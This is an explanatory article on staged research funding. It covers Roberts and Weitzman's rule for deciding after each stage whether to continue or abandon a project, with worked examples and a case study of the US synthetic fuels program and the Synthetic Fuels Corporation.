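# Staged research and development: when each completed stage informs the next decision

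## Why can a first step be worth taking when the whole project is not?

Staged research and development is the practice of paying for an uncertain project in parts and deciding, after each part, whether to pay for the next. An oil company surveys a field before it buys a rig, and an aircraft maker puts a small model in a wind tunnel before it builds the plane. Economists have studied the practice since the 1950s, because the usual test of an investment, total expected benefit against total expected cost, can lead a funder to turn down projects that deserve a start. ("Expected" here means the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.)

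A *stage* is a part of a project that the funder pays for separately, and whose result the funder learns before having to pay for the next part. After each stage, the funder makes a *stop-or-go decision* about whether to pay for the next stage or abandon the project. That decision should take into account the *cost to completion*, which is the expected spending still needed to finish all the remaining stages. It should ignore money already spent, called a *sunk cost*, because no later choice can recover it.

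Under the *all-or-nothing rule*, a funder backs a project only if its expected benefit exceeds its whole expected cost, as if nobody could stop it midway. The economists Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, point out that this rule is correct when the funder must make a single, final decision. Most projects allow more than one decision, and the extra value of being free to stop or change course after learning more is the project's *option value*.

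### A worked example

Suppose a project has two stages. Stage 1 costs $10 million and stage 2 costs $100 million. If both are completed, the project pays either $160 million or $40 million, with equal probability. Otherwise it pays nothing. Stage 1 reveals which payoff it will be.

A funder who must commit to both stages at the outset expects a payoff of 100 and a cost of 110. The project is worth −10, so the funder turns it down.

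If the funder instead pays for stage 1 alone, it can decide afterwards whether to spend another 100 on finishing. It continues if the payoff is going to be 160 and stops if the payoff is going to be 40, because finishing would then lose 60. The expected value of this plan is −10 + ½(160 − 100) = +20.

| Plan | Payoff is 160 | Payoff is 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to both stages | +50 | −70 | −10 |
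| Pay for stage 1, then decide | +50 | −10 | +20 |

The plans differ only in the bad case, where being able to stop reduces the loss from 70 to 10. This saves 60 half of the time, so the option value is 30, which raises the project's expected value from −10 to +20.

In this example, the funder must complete stage 1 to finish the project, and also learns from it. Roberts and Weitzman separate these two reasons for spending. A company pays for a seismic survey of an oil field only to learn whether a rig is worth building, since the survey does not change how much oil the rig will pump. If stage 1 were an optional test like this, the funder could skip it and spend 100 for an expected payoff of 100, but testing first would still be better than this net value of zero.

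### The two-stage condition

Weitzman, Newey and Rabin (1981), in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, a study of whether the US government should subsidize liquid fuel made from coal, put the example in general form. Let R be the mean payoff, and let K₁ and K₂ be the costs of the two stages. The result of stage 1 moves the expected payoff up or down by σ₁, with equal chance. Suppose the project fails the all-or-nothing test, so that R is less than K₁ + K₂. If starting makes sense at all, the right plan is then to continue after good news and stop after bad. That plan is worth starting if

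−K₁ + ½(R + σ₁ − K₂) > 0,

which rearranges to

**R + σ₁ > 2K₁ + K₂.**

In the worked example, R is 100 and σ₁ is 60, so the left side is 160, and the right side is 120. The cost of stage 1 counts twice because good news comes only half of the time, so on average the funder pays for two first stages for every project that goes on to a second. The inequality can also be written σ₁ − K₁ > (K₁ + K₂) − R. In this form, the size of the news minus the cost of stage 1 must exceed the amount by which the project's total cost exceeds R. In the example, these two amounts are 50 and 10.

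If the mean payoff stays at 100 but the spread shrinks, the staged plan loses value. It is worth +5 with payoffs of 130 or 70, breaks even at 120 or 80, and loses 5 at 110 or 90. Under the all-or-nothing rule, each of these projects is worth −10, the same as the original.

The condition does not depend on how bad the bad outcome is. Cutting the lower payoff from 40 to zero reduces the value of committing to both stages to −30, but the staged plan is still worth +20 because the funder never finishes the project in the bad case. The condition also does not depend on what the funder learns from the last stage. Weitzman and colleagues let stage 2 bring a further rise or fall of σ₂, which cancels out of the result because the funder has by then paid for everything and has no decision left that the news could improve.

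The first step can also be worth taking when the chance of good news is below one half. If that chance is p, the staged plan in the example is worth −10 + 60p, which is positive for any p above one in six.

News from the first stage has value only if some possible result would make the funder stop. If the two payoffs were 130 and 105, the funder would pay the 100 for stage 2 either way, and the freedom to stop would add nothing. The funder must also be able to stop. If the decision to begin is irrevocable, as Weitzman and colleagues note, the all-or-nothing calculation applies again. Roberts and Weitzman extend the same reasoning to projects that a funder can review continuously.

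### Money spent on projects that stop

In half of cases, the funder in the worked example abandons the project after spending 10 on the first stage. Weitzman and colleagues say that counting this spending as waste is the wrong way to view the problem, since the possibility of stopping is what made the project worth starting. On average, ten such projects would cost 100 in first stages, and five would go on, cost another 500 and pay back 800. The funder would end up 200 ahead despite abandoning the other five. If the chance of the high payoff were one in four, each project would still have an expected value of 5, even though a funder who made every decision correctly would abandon three out of four.

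The costly mistake is to go on after stage 1 has revealed a payoff of 40, losing a further 60 in order not to write off 10. The logic of sunk costs can also argue for finishing a project that will lose money overall. Had stage 1 revealed a payoff of 105, the whole outlay of 110 would exceed it, yet the funder should carry on, because the next 100 buys 105. (This assumes a funder who cares only about the average result. Roberts and Weitzman note that sunk costs can matter to one whose aversion to risk changes with wealth.)

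In a project with many stages, a poor result lowers expectations, but they may still be high enough to justify another stage. Webster, Fisher-Vanden and colleagues (2015) reached this conclusion from a case study of wind and solar power in *Should We Give Up After Solyndra?* Solyndra was a solar-panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011 after the US government had guaranteed its borrowing.

This defense of stopped projects is easy to abuse, because a sponsor can describe any failure afterwards as a sensible first step that turned out badly. The defense is only as good as the estimates made beforehand, and the two-stage condition depends on an estimate of the payoff after good news. If an honest estimate of that payoff had been 115 instead of 160, stage 1 would have had a negative expected value, −10 + ½(115 − 100) = −2.5. Weitzman and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the estimate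 does not tend to drift up or down as information comes in, though they acknowledge that other researchers had found such drift.

### Learning by spending and learning by waiting

In the worked example, nobody can learn the payoff without paying for stage 1. This is *technical uncertainty*, which shrinks only when someone spends money or acts. Uncertainty about whether a chemical process works is also technical. *Market uncertainty*, such as uncertainty about next year's oil price, resolves with time whether or not anyone acts.

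The economist Robert Pindyck distinguished two kinds of cost uncertainty in *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992). Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material a project will need, which a firm learns only by doing the work. Price uncertainty is about what labor and materials will cost, which changes regardless of what the firm does. Pindyck found that technical uncertainty makes investing more attractive, because each payment reveals something about the remaining cost as well as advancing the project. Price uncertainty makes investing less attractive, because prices may move against the firm after it has spent money it can't recover, and spending does nothing to reveal them.

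Suppose the payoff of 160 or 40 depends on an oil price that everyone will know in a year. A funder who pays for stage 1 now and then looks at the price still gets +20. A funder who waits, and starts only if the price is high, gets ½(160 − 110) = +25. Waiting avoids the cost of stage 1 in the half of cases where the price is low and the project is not worth finishing, which saves 5 on average. If a year's delay costs more than 5, perhaps because a rival gets there first, starting now is better. When the uncertainty is technical, by contrast, a funder who waits a year faces the same choice with the same odds.

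Many projects involve both kinds of uncertainty. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, divided the doubts about a new weapon into those about the cost and availability of the technical alternatives and those about how useful the weapon would be when it was ready, usually five to ten years later. Test flights can show whether a fighter plane performs as hoped, but not whether the air force will want it a decade later.

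### From weapons to energy

Burton Klein worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied development policy for the US Air Force. His colleague Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, had already used sequential-decision theory, the mathematics of choices made in sequence as information arrives, to ask how many competing projects the Air Force should run at once while they were still cheap. Klein drew on about fifty case studies, mostly military. Of six fighter planes his group examined, four ended up with engines other than the planned ones, five needed extensive airframe changes, and only one had both the technology and the role its planners intended.

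Klein concluded that development is essentially a process of learning, and that a funder's strategy should depend on how early the learning comes. If a system costs $100 million and nobody can improve on the first estimates without spending all of it, the funder may as well treat those estimates as certain. If spending $15 or $20 million considerably reduces the uncertainty, the funder should carry candidates through the early work and weed them out. Klein thought the first case was rare. With jet engines, for example, a preliminary model costing $5 to $15 million allowed much better predictions of final performance than a design study did, even though serious trouble could still turn up after $150 million had been spent.

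His statistics were thinner, covering 35 forecasts of delivery dates from eight missile programs and 71 cost estimates from 22 weapon systems. The errors shrank at a roughly steady rate over the time a program lasted. Since the first half of that time typically took well under half of the budget, Klein argued that a dollar spent early produced more learning than a dollar spent later.

Frederic Scherer, of a Harvard project on weapons buying, disputed parts of this in a comment printed with Klein's paper. He agreed that doubts about technical feasibility and performance fall sharply early on. But he thought that forecasts of time and cost improve only at a steady rate, and that doubts about reliability, operating cost and military usefulness usually last until late in development. An early test is therefore worth much more for a radical design, which may not work at all, than for a modest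 improvement whose value depends on reliability.

Scherer also guessed that unforeseeable and unavoidable technical difficulties explained less than 30 percent of the departures from planned time and cost. He blamed the rest on people who shaded estimates to sell a program or changed plans on purpose. If he was right, a careful study of existing technology would have revealed some of what these programs learned by building hardware. Klein wanted much more evidence before accepting the figure, and Scherer conceded that military and commercial secrecy kept most of the useful case studies from being published.

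The formal models came out of energy research. After the oil embargo of 1973, US government documents widely discussed crash programs to build a synthetic fuel industry. In *Optimal search for the best alternative*, a report for the MIT Energy Laboratory, Weitzman (1978) worked out the order in which to investigate rival projects. Roberts and Weitzman (1979) followed with the first version of their funding model, written under the same US Department of Energy contract and paid for in part by the laboratory's solar cell project. Their model covered research that a funder pays for in stages and can abandon partway, which Weitzman (1979) acknowledged leaving out of the search model when he published it in *Econometrica*.

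To get a usable formula, Roberts and Weitzman had to assume how fast uncertainty about the payoff shrinks as the remaining cost falls. In a footnote to the 1981 version, they read Klein as suggesting that uncertainty falls faster than the remaining cost, and Scherer as replying that the reverse is likely in many cases. They assumed that the two fall in exact proportion, called this a natural compromise, and defended it partly by noting that so little was known about how research reduces uncertainty in practice.

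## When should a staged project be continued or dropped?

A project can deserve another stage even when its expected benefit is below its expected cost. The *cutoff* is the lowest expected benefit at which it is still right to continue. Roberts and Weitzman found a formula for the cutoff that applies to projects with many stages and needs only three numbers.

### What the model assumes

The stages come in a fixed order, and the funder gets the benefit only by completing them all. C is the cost to completion. The benefit is what the funder would get by forcing the project through to the end, and it can be negative, for example if a new process turns out worse than the one it was meant to replace.

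The funder's belief about the benefit follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. About two-thirds of the probability lies within one σ of the mean. Roberts and Weitzman treat the benefit as the sum of many small, independent contributions, one from each stage. Completing a stage reveals its contribution, which moves μ up or down and reduces σ. The funder can't predict which way μ will move, because μ already includes any improvement the funder could foresee.

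The model also assumes that σ shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, C. Spending the first half of the money therefore halves σ, which removes three-quarters of the variance, σ². Finally, the model assumes that review is continuous, meaning that each stage is tiny compared with the whole project and the funder can stop at any point.

### The rule

The funder should continue if and only if

**C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ],**

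where Y is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The right side is the average value of Y when Y is at least μ, and it equals σφ(μ/σ) / (1 − Φ(μ/σ)). Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

The rule uses the average of the values above μ on a bell curve centered on zero with spread σ. If C and σ are both 100 and μ is 60, the average is about 121, which exceeds 100, so the funder should continue. If μ is instead 20, the average is about 93, so the funder should stop. The cutoff is the value of μ at which the average is 100.

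| σ (with C = 100) | Cutoff for μ | Cutoff under the all-or-nothing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79 | 100 |
| 100 | 30 | 100 |
| 125 | about 0 | 100 |
| 200 | −104 | 100 |

The cutoff is below C as long as any uncertainty remains, and it approaches C as σ approaches zero. It rises when finishing costs more and falls when the benefit is more uncertain. As the project advances, σ and C shrink together, so the cutoff moves toward zero in a straight line. If C and σ both start at 100, the cutoff is 30 at first and 15 when half of the cost remains.

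The rule is hard to explain intuitively because Y is not the project's benefit. Y's curve is centered on zero, while the benefit's curve is centered on μ. Roberts and Weitzman offer a geometric picture, in which the part of the curve above the cutoff balances at C, but they say the real justification is the proof. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, also conceded that the formula has no simple explanation.

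### Where the rule comes from

If σ = aC, where a is a constant, then the remaining variance falls by about 2a²C·dC when the funder spends a small amount dC. The resulting change in the mean μ has this same variance. The mean therefore follows a random walk whose steps are large when much of the project remains and shrink as the project nears completion.

Let V be the value of the project when the funder makes the best decision at every point. While the project is running, V equals the average of what it will be after the next small step, minus the cost of that step. In the limit of very small steps, this becomes an equation of the kind that physicists use for the spread of heat:

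a²C · ∂²V/∂μ² − ∂V/∂C = 1.

Three conditions determine the solution. When no cost remains, the funder takes the benefit if it is positive and otherwise walks away, so V is the larger of μ and zero. At the cutoff, V is zero because the funder is indifferent between stopping and continuing. The slope of V with respect to μ must also be zero there. If the slope were positive, a funder at the cutoff could pay dC for one more small step, gain an amount proportional to √dC if the news was good, and stop if it was bad. For a tiny step, dC is far smaller than √dC, so continuing would be profitable and this point could not be the cutoff.

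V also scales with μ and C. All three are amounts of money, so switching from dollars to cents can't change the decision, and doubling both μ and C doubles V. The cutoff must therefore be a fixed multiple of C. If μ* is the cutoff, the solution can be written as

V = (μ − C) + E[max(Y − μ, 0)] / P(Y ≥ μ*).

The first part is the project's value under the all-or-nothing rule, and the second is its option value. At μ = μ*, the option value is E[Y | Y ≥ μ*] − μ*, so setting V to zero gives C = E[Y | Y ≥ μ*], which is the rule.

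The same formula gives the chance that the funder will finish the project. An extra dollar of benefit is worth something only if the funder finishes it, so this chance equals the slope of V with respect to μ. The table shows the results when C and σ are both 100.

| Expected benefit μ | Value if the funder must finish | Value if the funder can stop | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −70 | 0 | 0% |
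| 60 | −40 | +4 | 28% |
| 100 | 0 | +22 | 58% |
| 200 | +100 | +102 | 94% |

Being able to stop adds 44 to the value of a project with an expected benefit of 60, but only 2 to one with an expected benefit of 200, because a funder will almost never stop such a strong project.

### How a negative cutoff can be right

When σ is 200, the funder should continue even if the expected benefit before costs is −100. A simpler project with two stages shows why. Suppose a project is equally likely to yield 300 or −500, so its expected benefit is −100. A first stage costing 10 reveals which it will be, and a second stage costing 90 completes the project. The funder will stop after the first stage in the bad case, so the loss of 500 lowers the expected benefit but never occurs. The plan is therefore worth −10 + ½(300 − 90) = +95.

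In the continuous model, a project with μ = −50, σ = 200 and C = 100 is worth about +4 at the start, although the funder will finish it only about one time in seven. Its cutoff rises toward zero as the work advances, so if the estimate stays at −50, the funder should stop after spending slightly more than half of the money. Roberts and Weitzman point out that stopping in this way is typical when the cutoff is negative. A project with a negative expected benefit needs good results to continue, whereas average results are enough when the cutoff is positive.

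They also found that a funder close to a negative cutoff would prefer a longer, more expensive project if the extra stages raised uncertainty in proportion to cost. With μ at zero, doubling C from 100 to 200 and σ from 200 to 400 raises the project's value from about 14 to about 29. This holds only if the added stages really could bring large gains.

### Uncertain costs and uncertain benefits

Roberts and Weitzman allow the cost of each stage to be uncertain, but this uncertainty doesn't affect their rule, which uses the expected cost to completion. They assume the cost of one stage reveals nothing about the cost of the next, so when the funder learns that a stage cost 15 instead of 10, the money is already spent and the remaining decisions are unchanged. News about the benefit, by contrast, can change what the funder does next.

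The result no longer holds if early costs predict later ones. Suppose a project has a certain benefit of 100 and a first stage that costs 10, which reveals whether the second will cost 40 or 160, with equal chance. Committing to both stages at the start is worth 100 − 10 − 100 = −10. Paying for the first stage and finishing only if the second is cheap is worth −10 + ½(100 − 40) = +20. Uncertainty about cost has the same effect here as uncertainty about the benefit. Pindyck studied this technical uncertainty about cost in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*. If early stages go over budget, the funder should therefore ask whether the cause was a one-time accident or a problem that will also affect later stages.

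Roberts and Weitzman show that uncertainty about a project's benefit affects the decision to continue only if the project will resolve it before the end. Suppose the benefit has a total standard deviation of 125, including an independent component of 75 that development can never remove. The removable part has a standard deviation of 100, since 125² = 100² + 75². Using 100 in the formula gives the correct cutoff of 30, whereas using 125 would give about zero.

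### When the learning comes early or late

Uncertainty need not shrink in proportion to the remaining cost. Roberts and Weitzman also consider σ = kCᵞ, where σ is the uncertainty, C is the remaining cost, and k and γ are positive constants. If γ is above 1, uncertainty falls faster than the remaining cost, as Klein thought it did in weapons development. If γ is below 1, it falls more slowly, as Scherer thought it often did.

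| γ | Variance removed by the first half of the money | Cutoff compared with C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | Very lenient early, close to C at the end |
| 1 | 75% | A fixed multiple of C throughout |
| ½ | 50% | Close to C early, very lenient at the end |

Wind-tunnel tests on small models of a new aircraft are an example of γ above 1. The tests remove much of the uncertainty but barely reduce the cost of developing the plane, so the funder should be lenient about continuing the project at first. By the final stages, little is left to learn, so the decision is close to the ordinary comparison of benefit and remaining cost.

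The case γ = ½ arises when all stages are alike and each dollar reveals the same amount. A large project of this kind must nearly pass the all-or-nothing test before it is worth starting, because the funder has to spend a lot to learn much. Near the end, the remaining doubt is large relative to the remaining cost, so finding out costs little and the cutoff drops below zero.

Roberts and Weitzman found no explicit formula when γ differs from 1, so they proved how the cutoff behaves when C is very large or very small and computed the rest numerically for γ = ½ and γ = 2. Anyone who applies the simple formula, which assumes γ = 1, must therefore judge whether the project's learning comes early or late. A funder who used γ = 1 for a project whose learning comes late would be too generous at the start.

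A funder who can choose the order of the stages should begin with those that reveal the most per dollar. Suppose a product needs two components, each with a 50% chance of failing, and pays 300 if both work. Testing one costs 10 and testing the other costs 100. The expected payoff is 75 in either order. Starting with the cheap test costs 10 + ½(100) = 60 on average, so the project is worth 15. Starting with the expensive test costs 100 + ½(10) = 105 on average, so the project is worth −30.

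Roberts and Weitzman consider γ = ½ a natural lower limit when a project consists of many independent stages. A lower value would mean that the most informative stages came last, and a funder who could reorder the stages would move those earlier. Sometimes the order can't be changed, though. For example, a flight test has to wait until the airplane is built.

### When the stages are optional tests

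Some stages, like the seismic survey, are optional tests. A firm with a new product, for example, can at any time launch it, abandon it or pay for more market research. Roberts and Weitzman call this the *two-sided* case because the decision has an upper cutoff, above which the firm should launch without further tests, and a lower one, below which it should give up.

The two cutoffs are equally far from zero. If b is that distance, it satisfies

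C = σφ(b/σ) / (2Φ(b/σ) − 1).

C is now the cost of completing all the optional research. With C = 100, b is about 12 when σ is 50, about 46 when σ is 100, and about 161 when σ is 200. The cutoffs move toward zero if that research becomes more expensive.

Suppose an electricity company has decided to build either a coal or a nuclear power station. Let μ be the expected benefit of the nuclear plant minus that of the coal plant. Swapping the names of the plants only changes the sign of μ, so by symmetry the same lead justifies building either one without more research. With C and σ at 100, the company should keep studying the options until one leads by about 46. If the two look equally good, Roberts and Weitzman conclude that the company should seek more information, whatever the research costs, as long as any uncertainty remains.

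This conclusion depends on the company being able to buy research in arbitrarily small amounts. If the only available study costs 100 and would remove all the uncertainty, the company can expect to gain only 0.4σ from choosing the better plant afterwards. When σ is 100, the expected gain is 40, so the study is not worth buying.

### How far the assumptions hold

Real funders review projects at a few milestones, and Weitzman and colleagues suspected that three or four possible stopping points would be as good in practice as infinitely many. Their own calculations give some reason to doubt this. In every case they tried, the shortfall in expected benefit that a funder should tolerate was less than half as large with one stopping point as with continuous review.

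The example in which C and σ both equal 100 supports the same conclusion. With continuous review, the cutoff is 30. If the funder can decide only after spending all the money, when the only choice left is whether to use the result, the cutoff is 90. Adding a review halfway through lowers it only to about 77. A funder that reviews a project twice but applies the continuous-review formula will therefore start some projects it should turn down. The error matters most near the cutoff and very little for strong projects, which are worth almost the same whether or not the funder can stop them.

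Assuming a normal distribution is less restrictive than it looks. Roberts and Weitzman show that the distribution is normal if news arrives gradually and the funder knows in advance how much uncertainty each stage will remove, though not what the stage will reveal. The second condition excludes tests that may turn out inconclusive. Weitzman and colleagues add that the shape of the distribution for bad outcomes hardly matters, because the funder will have stopped before reaching them. A mistake about the chance of a very good outcome would affect the formula's result more.

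Projects that advance through sudden breakthroughs don't fit the assumption that news arrives gradually. Roberts and Weitzman suggested calling them "Eureka" projects and left them for others to analyze. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (2022) models a project with two stages, each finishing at a random time, and a final deadline. The funder's rule is then a deadline for the first stage. Suppose the work costs 10 a year, each stage takes two years on average, the finished project is worth 60, and the final deadline is at six years. The funder should stop if the first stage is still unfinished after about 4.6 years, because too little time would remain for the second.

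The rule also assumes a funder who cares only about the average result. A government with hundreds of projects may come close to fitting this assumption, but a small firm with only one may not be able to afford a project that it will abandon six times out of seven. Such a firm could reasonably turn down projects with negative cutoffs that it would start under the rule.

Weitzman and colleagues describe their version of the model as "essentially timeless" because it leaves out the best timing and speed of development. If each month of work delays something valuable, a funder can include the delay in the running cost, as Roberts and Weitzman do when they compare two power stations. Counting the delay this way still doesn't show whether it is better to work faster or to wait for news that will arrive anyway.

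Biased estimates are probably the most serious practical problem. The rule depends on both the mean and the spread of the estimate, so a sponsor can win funding by exaggerating either. With C at 100, raising the claimed σ from 100 to 125 lowers the cutoff from 30 to about zero. A sponsor who admits that a project looks poor on average can still get it funded by overstating how uncertain its value is.

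A funder can check this claim as the project goes on. If σ is 100, spending the first half of the money should typically move the estimated benefit up or down by about 87. One project whose estimate barely moves is weak evidence against the claim, because small changes sometimes happen by chance. But if the estimates barely move across many projects from the same sponsor, the sponsor has been overstating how much there was to learn.

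### Later models

In the original model, μ changes only when the funder spends money, so a funder who stops learns nothing more and has no reason to start again. Market uncertainty can provide a reason, because a project that is not worth continuing at today's oil price may be worth continuing at next year's. Dropping a project for good and suspending it are then different decisions, but the rule does not distinguish between them. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* partly addresses this by modeling changing input prices.

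Roberts and Weitzman also let the funder buy one stage at a time, but a company planning a clinical trial may have to commit to recruitment and manufacturing well before it knows whether it will need them. *Sequential Search with Planning* (Sonal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies a searcher who must pay in advance for access to later stages and can buy more access along the way. Each stage offers a separate reward, and the searcher keeps the best one found.

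In their example, an oil company can drill up to three stages, each costing 10 and offering an even chance of reserves worth 100. After two stages, a company that has already paid for access to the third should continue unless its best find is worth at least 80. If access would cost another 10, that threshold falls to 60. A company with a find worth 70 should therefore continue only if it has already paid for access. The earlier payment matters only because it reduces the cost of continuing, so this is consistent with the advice to ignore sunk costs.

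The best plan in this example is to buy access to one stage at first and pay for more only if drilling finds nothing. This plan is worth 52.5, compared with 25 for buying access to all three stages at the start. Sonal and colleagues find that paying for more access upfront becomes more attractive when each stage has a meaningful chance of a very large reward.

A developer may also be able to return to an earlier version instead of abandoning the project. Oliveros (2025), in *Active Product Development*, models a product whose quality rises and falls at random while the developer pays to work on it. At any time, the developer can launch the best version so far, restart from it for a fixed fee, or give up. The developer discounts future payoffs.

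The right response to a setback depends on how good the best version so far is. Early on, when no version is worth much, the developer should drop the project after a large enough setback. Once there is a good version to return to, the developer should restart from it instead, and as that version improves, smaller setbacks should be enough to prompt a restart. When the best version is good enough to sell, the developer should launch it after a setback.

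## What did the rule say about making fuel from coal?

In 1980, published estimates of the cost of making liquid fuel from coal ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel, while oil cost about $30. The crash programs under discussion aimed to build an industry producing one or two million barrels a day. Weitzman and colleagues used the funding rule to ask whether the fuel looked promising enough to study further, because they thought that whether to launch a crash program was the wrong question.

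They also had to explain why the government should pay for the first stage. A company that builds the first large plant shows everyone what the fuel actually costs, but it keeps only a fraction of the profits of the industry that follows. So it may refuse to pay for a first stage that is worth the money for the country as a whole.

### The inputs

| Input | Value (1980 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Subsidy needed to complete the program | $10 billion |
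| Uncertainty about cost that the program would remove (one standard deviation) | $10 a barrel |
| Size of the industry, if the fuel proves worth making | 1 million barrels a day, 325 days a year |
| Delay before the industry starts | 10 years |
| Real interest rate | 5% |

At 5 percent interest, saving one dollar a barrel on that output, forever but starting in ten years, is worth about $3.9 billion today. An uncertainty of $10 a barrel therefore amounts to about $39 billion, and the government could remove it for $10 billion. The rule is very lenient because the government could learn so much for that price. Under this rule, the government should start as long as it expects the fuel to cost no more than $11 a barrel above the price of oil, even though an industry with costs that high would lose about $43 billion. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it should start only if it expects the fuel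 to cost about $2.50 a barrel less than oil.

The $10 billion would pay for three to five full-size plants, each able to make 50,000 barrels a day by a different process. Energy specialists told the economists that building and running one such plant would reveal most of what could be learned about its process.

The $10 of uncertainty had weaker support. Nobody had published such a number, so Weitzman and colleagues pieced it together from congressional testimony, a study of cost growth in first-of-a-kind energy plants, and conversations with specialists. But it affects the cutoff more than the size of the subsidy does. If the program would remove only $5 of uncertainty, the cutoff falls from $11 to about $2.50. Doubling the subsidy to $20 billion lowers the cutoff only to about $5.

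### Fourteen dollars against eleven

Weitzman and colleagues put the expected cost of the fuel at $44 a barrel. Industry figures implied about $34, but Weitzman and colleagues regarded those as best-case projections and added $10 for overruns. The fuel would therefore cost $14 a barrel more than oil, which was $3 above the rule's limit.

However, the rule depends on the gap between the cost of the fuel and the price of oil in 1990, when the industry would start. One popular approach assumed that the cost would stay at $44 while the real price of oil grew by, say, 4 percent a year. Oil would then cost more than $44 by 1990, and the fuel would be profitable without any research program. The opposite approach assumed that the gap would stay at $14. History supported this assumption, because for more than 25 years estimates of the cost of synthetic fuel had stayed just above the price of oil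 and had jumped when oil prices jumped.

Weitzman and colleagues thought the truth lay in between. If only the cost of coal, about $12 of the $44, rose in step with oil prices, real oil prices would have to grow by at least 1.5 percent a year, to about $35 by 1990, for the gap to shrink to $11. If half of the cost did, they would have to grow by 3.2 percent a year, to about $41. The economists found such growth plausible and concluded that the government should start, but not if it expected real oil prices to stay flat.

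The rule could favor starting the program even when the chance to start it was worth little. If oil prices grew by 2 percent a year and only the cost of coal rose with them, the expected gap would be about $10. In the model, the chance to start the program would then be worth only about $50 million, compared with a possible outlay of $10 billion. With growth of 4 percent, it would be worth about $2 billion.

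The fuel also had only about a 14 percent chance of turning out cheaper than oil, given an expected gap of $11 and a standard deviation of $10. Weitzman and colleagues said that the small chance of a very good outcome was the entire reason to begin. They advised the government to drop the program after a disaster, or even if expectations stayed the same for some time. Because the cutoff tightens as the money is spent, a program that started with an expected gap of $10 and produced no encouraging results should end after spending about $900 million.

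### How many chances to stop?

The $11 cutoff assumes continuous review. Weitzman and colleagues expected a program with three or four stopping points to come close to this. As a check, the table shows results from their model for programs with one, two or three stages of equal cost. A decision follows each stage, and the last is whether to build the industry.

| Number of decisions | Largest acceptable gap | Oil price growth needed if only coal costs follow oil | Growth needed if half of all costs follow oil |
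|---|---|---|---|
| One | $3.40 | 4.6% a year | 8.4% a year |
| Two | $5.40 | 3.9% | 7.3% |
| Three | $6.40 | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Continuous review | $11 | 1.5% | 3.2% |

With three decisions, starting is justified only if oil prices grow about twice as fast as the economists had required. They called their conclusion fairly robust because it held under many changes to the subsidy and the uncertainty, but it is much less robust to the change to three decisions.

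Three may be a fair guess at the number of decisions the program would have allowed. Each plant would use about a quarter of the budget and take years to build. The government could stop between plants if it built them one after another, but the program would then take far longer than ten years. If it built them at the same time, their results would arrive together. The government would also have some chances to stop during design and construction, but the cost of the finished fuel, which a funder most wants to know, becomes clear only when a plant runs.

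### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation

The government had already chosen a different program. In June 1980, the U.S. Congress passed the *Energy Security Act* (1980), which set a national goal of 500,000 barrels a day of synthetic fuel capacity by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. The act also created the United States Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help private companies build the plants, mainly by guaranteeing their loans or the price of their fuel. The Corporation could draw on as much as $88 billion over twelve years, according to *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy* (Rothberg, 1983), a briefing for Congress.

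On paper, the Act required a decision on whether to continue after the first stage. The Corporation would begin with up to $20 billion and support a variety of technologies. Within four years, it had to send Congress a strategy, with findings on the cost, feasibility and environmental effects of every project it had funded. Congress would then have to vote to release any of the remaining $68 billion.

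Congress would have had to vote on the second payment before it knew the results of the first, so the first $20 billion was not really a stage. The strategy was due in mid-1984, and the Corporation could ask for at most one more year. But Rothberg estimated early in 1983 that the funded plants would need another five to seven years to reach full production and provide reliable information.

Hans Landsberg, of the research institute Resources for the Future, argued in *The Death of Synfuels*, published in *Resources*, that learning should have been the main aim and that the production target distorted the effort. Meeting that target of 500,000 barrels a day meant finding sites for ten full-size plants and getting them all working within seven years, when nobody had yet built one.

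The Corporation moved slowly. According to Resources' *Synfuels* (1983), its new board had no quorum until October 1981, and it wavered between producing fuel quickly and trying a variety of technologies. In February 1982, the board accepted that the goals would be hard to meet and chose the variety of technologies. Rothberg thought even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major accomplishment. *Fueled by Crisis*, Breetz's 2012 dissertation on American fuel policy, counts the Corporation among three "crash programs", though that term describes the Act better than what the board did.

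Oil prices had begun falling in the spring of 1981. A year later, Exxon pulled out of Colony, the largest planned project, which would have made oil from shale. The plant's estimated cost had more than doubled from $3.5 billion, and its oil would have cost around $100 a barrel. Other companies withdrew too, and none of the proposals from the Corporation's first round survived past December 1982. In 1984, Congress took back $7.2 billion of the first $20 billion, according to EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation*. Congress abolished the Corporation in December 1985, effective the following April.

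### What the money bought

By 1986, the Corporation had put about $1 billion into projects, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group. That was a small part of what Congress had offered. Price guarantees limited the risk further, because the government pays under a guarantee only if the plant produces fuel.

Loan guarantees work the other way, because the government must pay if a project fails and so gives up much of its freedom to stop. The Energy Department had guaranteed a $1.5 billion loan for Great Plains, a plant in North Dakota that turned coal into gas. The plant worked, but its owners abandoned it in 1985 as unprofitable without more aid, and the department ended up running it and looking for a buyer.

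The Corporation faced a stop-or-go decision over a shale-oil plant that Union Oil built in Colorado. The Energy Department had promised $400 million in price guarantees in 1981, and the company finished the plant in 1983, but technical faults kept it from working properly. In October 1985, the Corporation offered another $500 million in guarantees to modify it. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the deal promised the company $67.87 a barrel when oil sold for about $25. Energy Secretary John Herrington objected that the technical benefits were too small for the price.

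Under the funding rule, the first $400 million should not affect the decision about further aid. That aid would make sense only if the modified plant might reveal a way to make oil at a competitive price, and a price guarantee at more than twice the market price suggests that few people expected this. *Alternative fuels*, a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, later advised against spending the extra money.

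### Did the episode test the rule?

Nobody ran the program that Weitzman and colleagues had proposed, so the Corporation's failure isn't direct evidence against their rule. Even a failure of their own program would have been weak evidence, since they expected it to fail about six times out of seven. They had also said that the government should not start if it expected flat oil prices, and prices fell.

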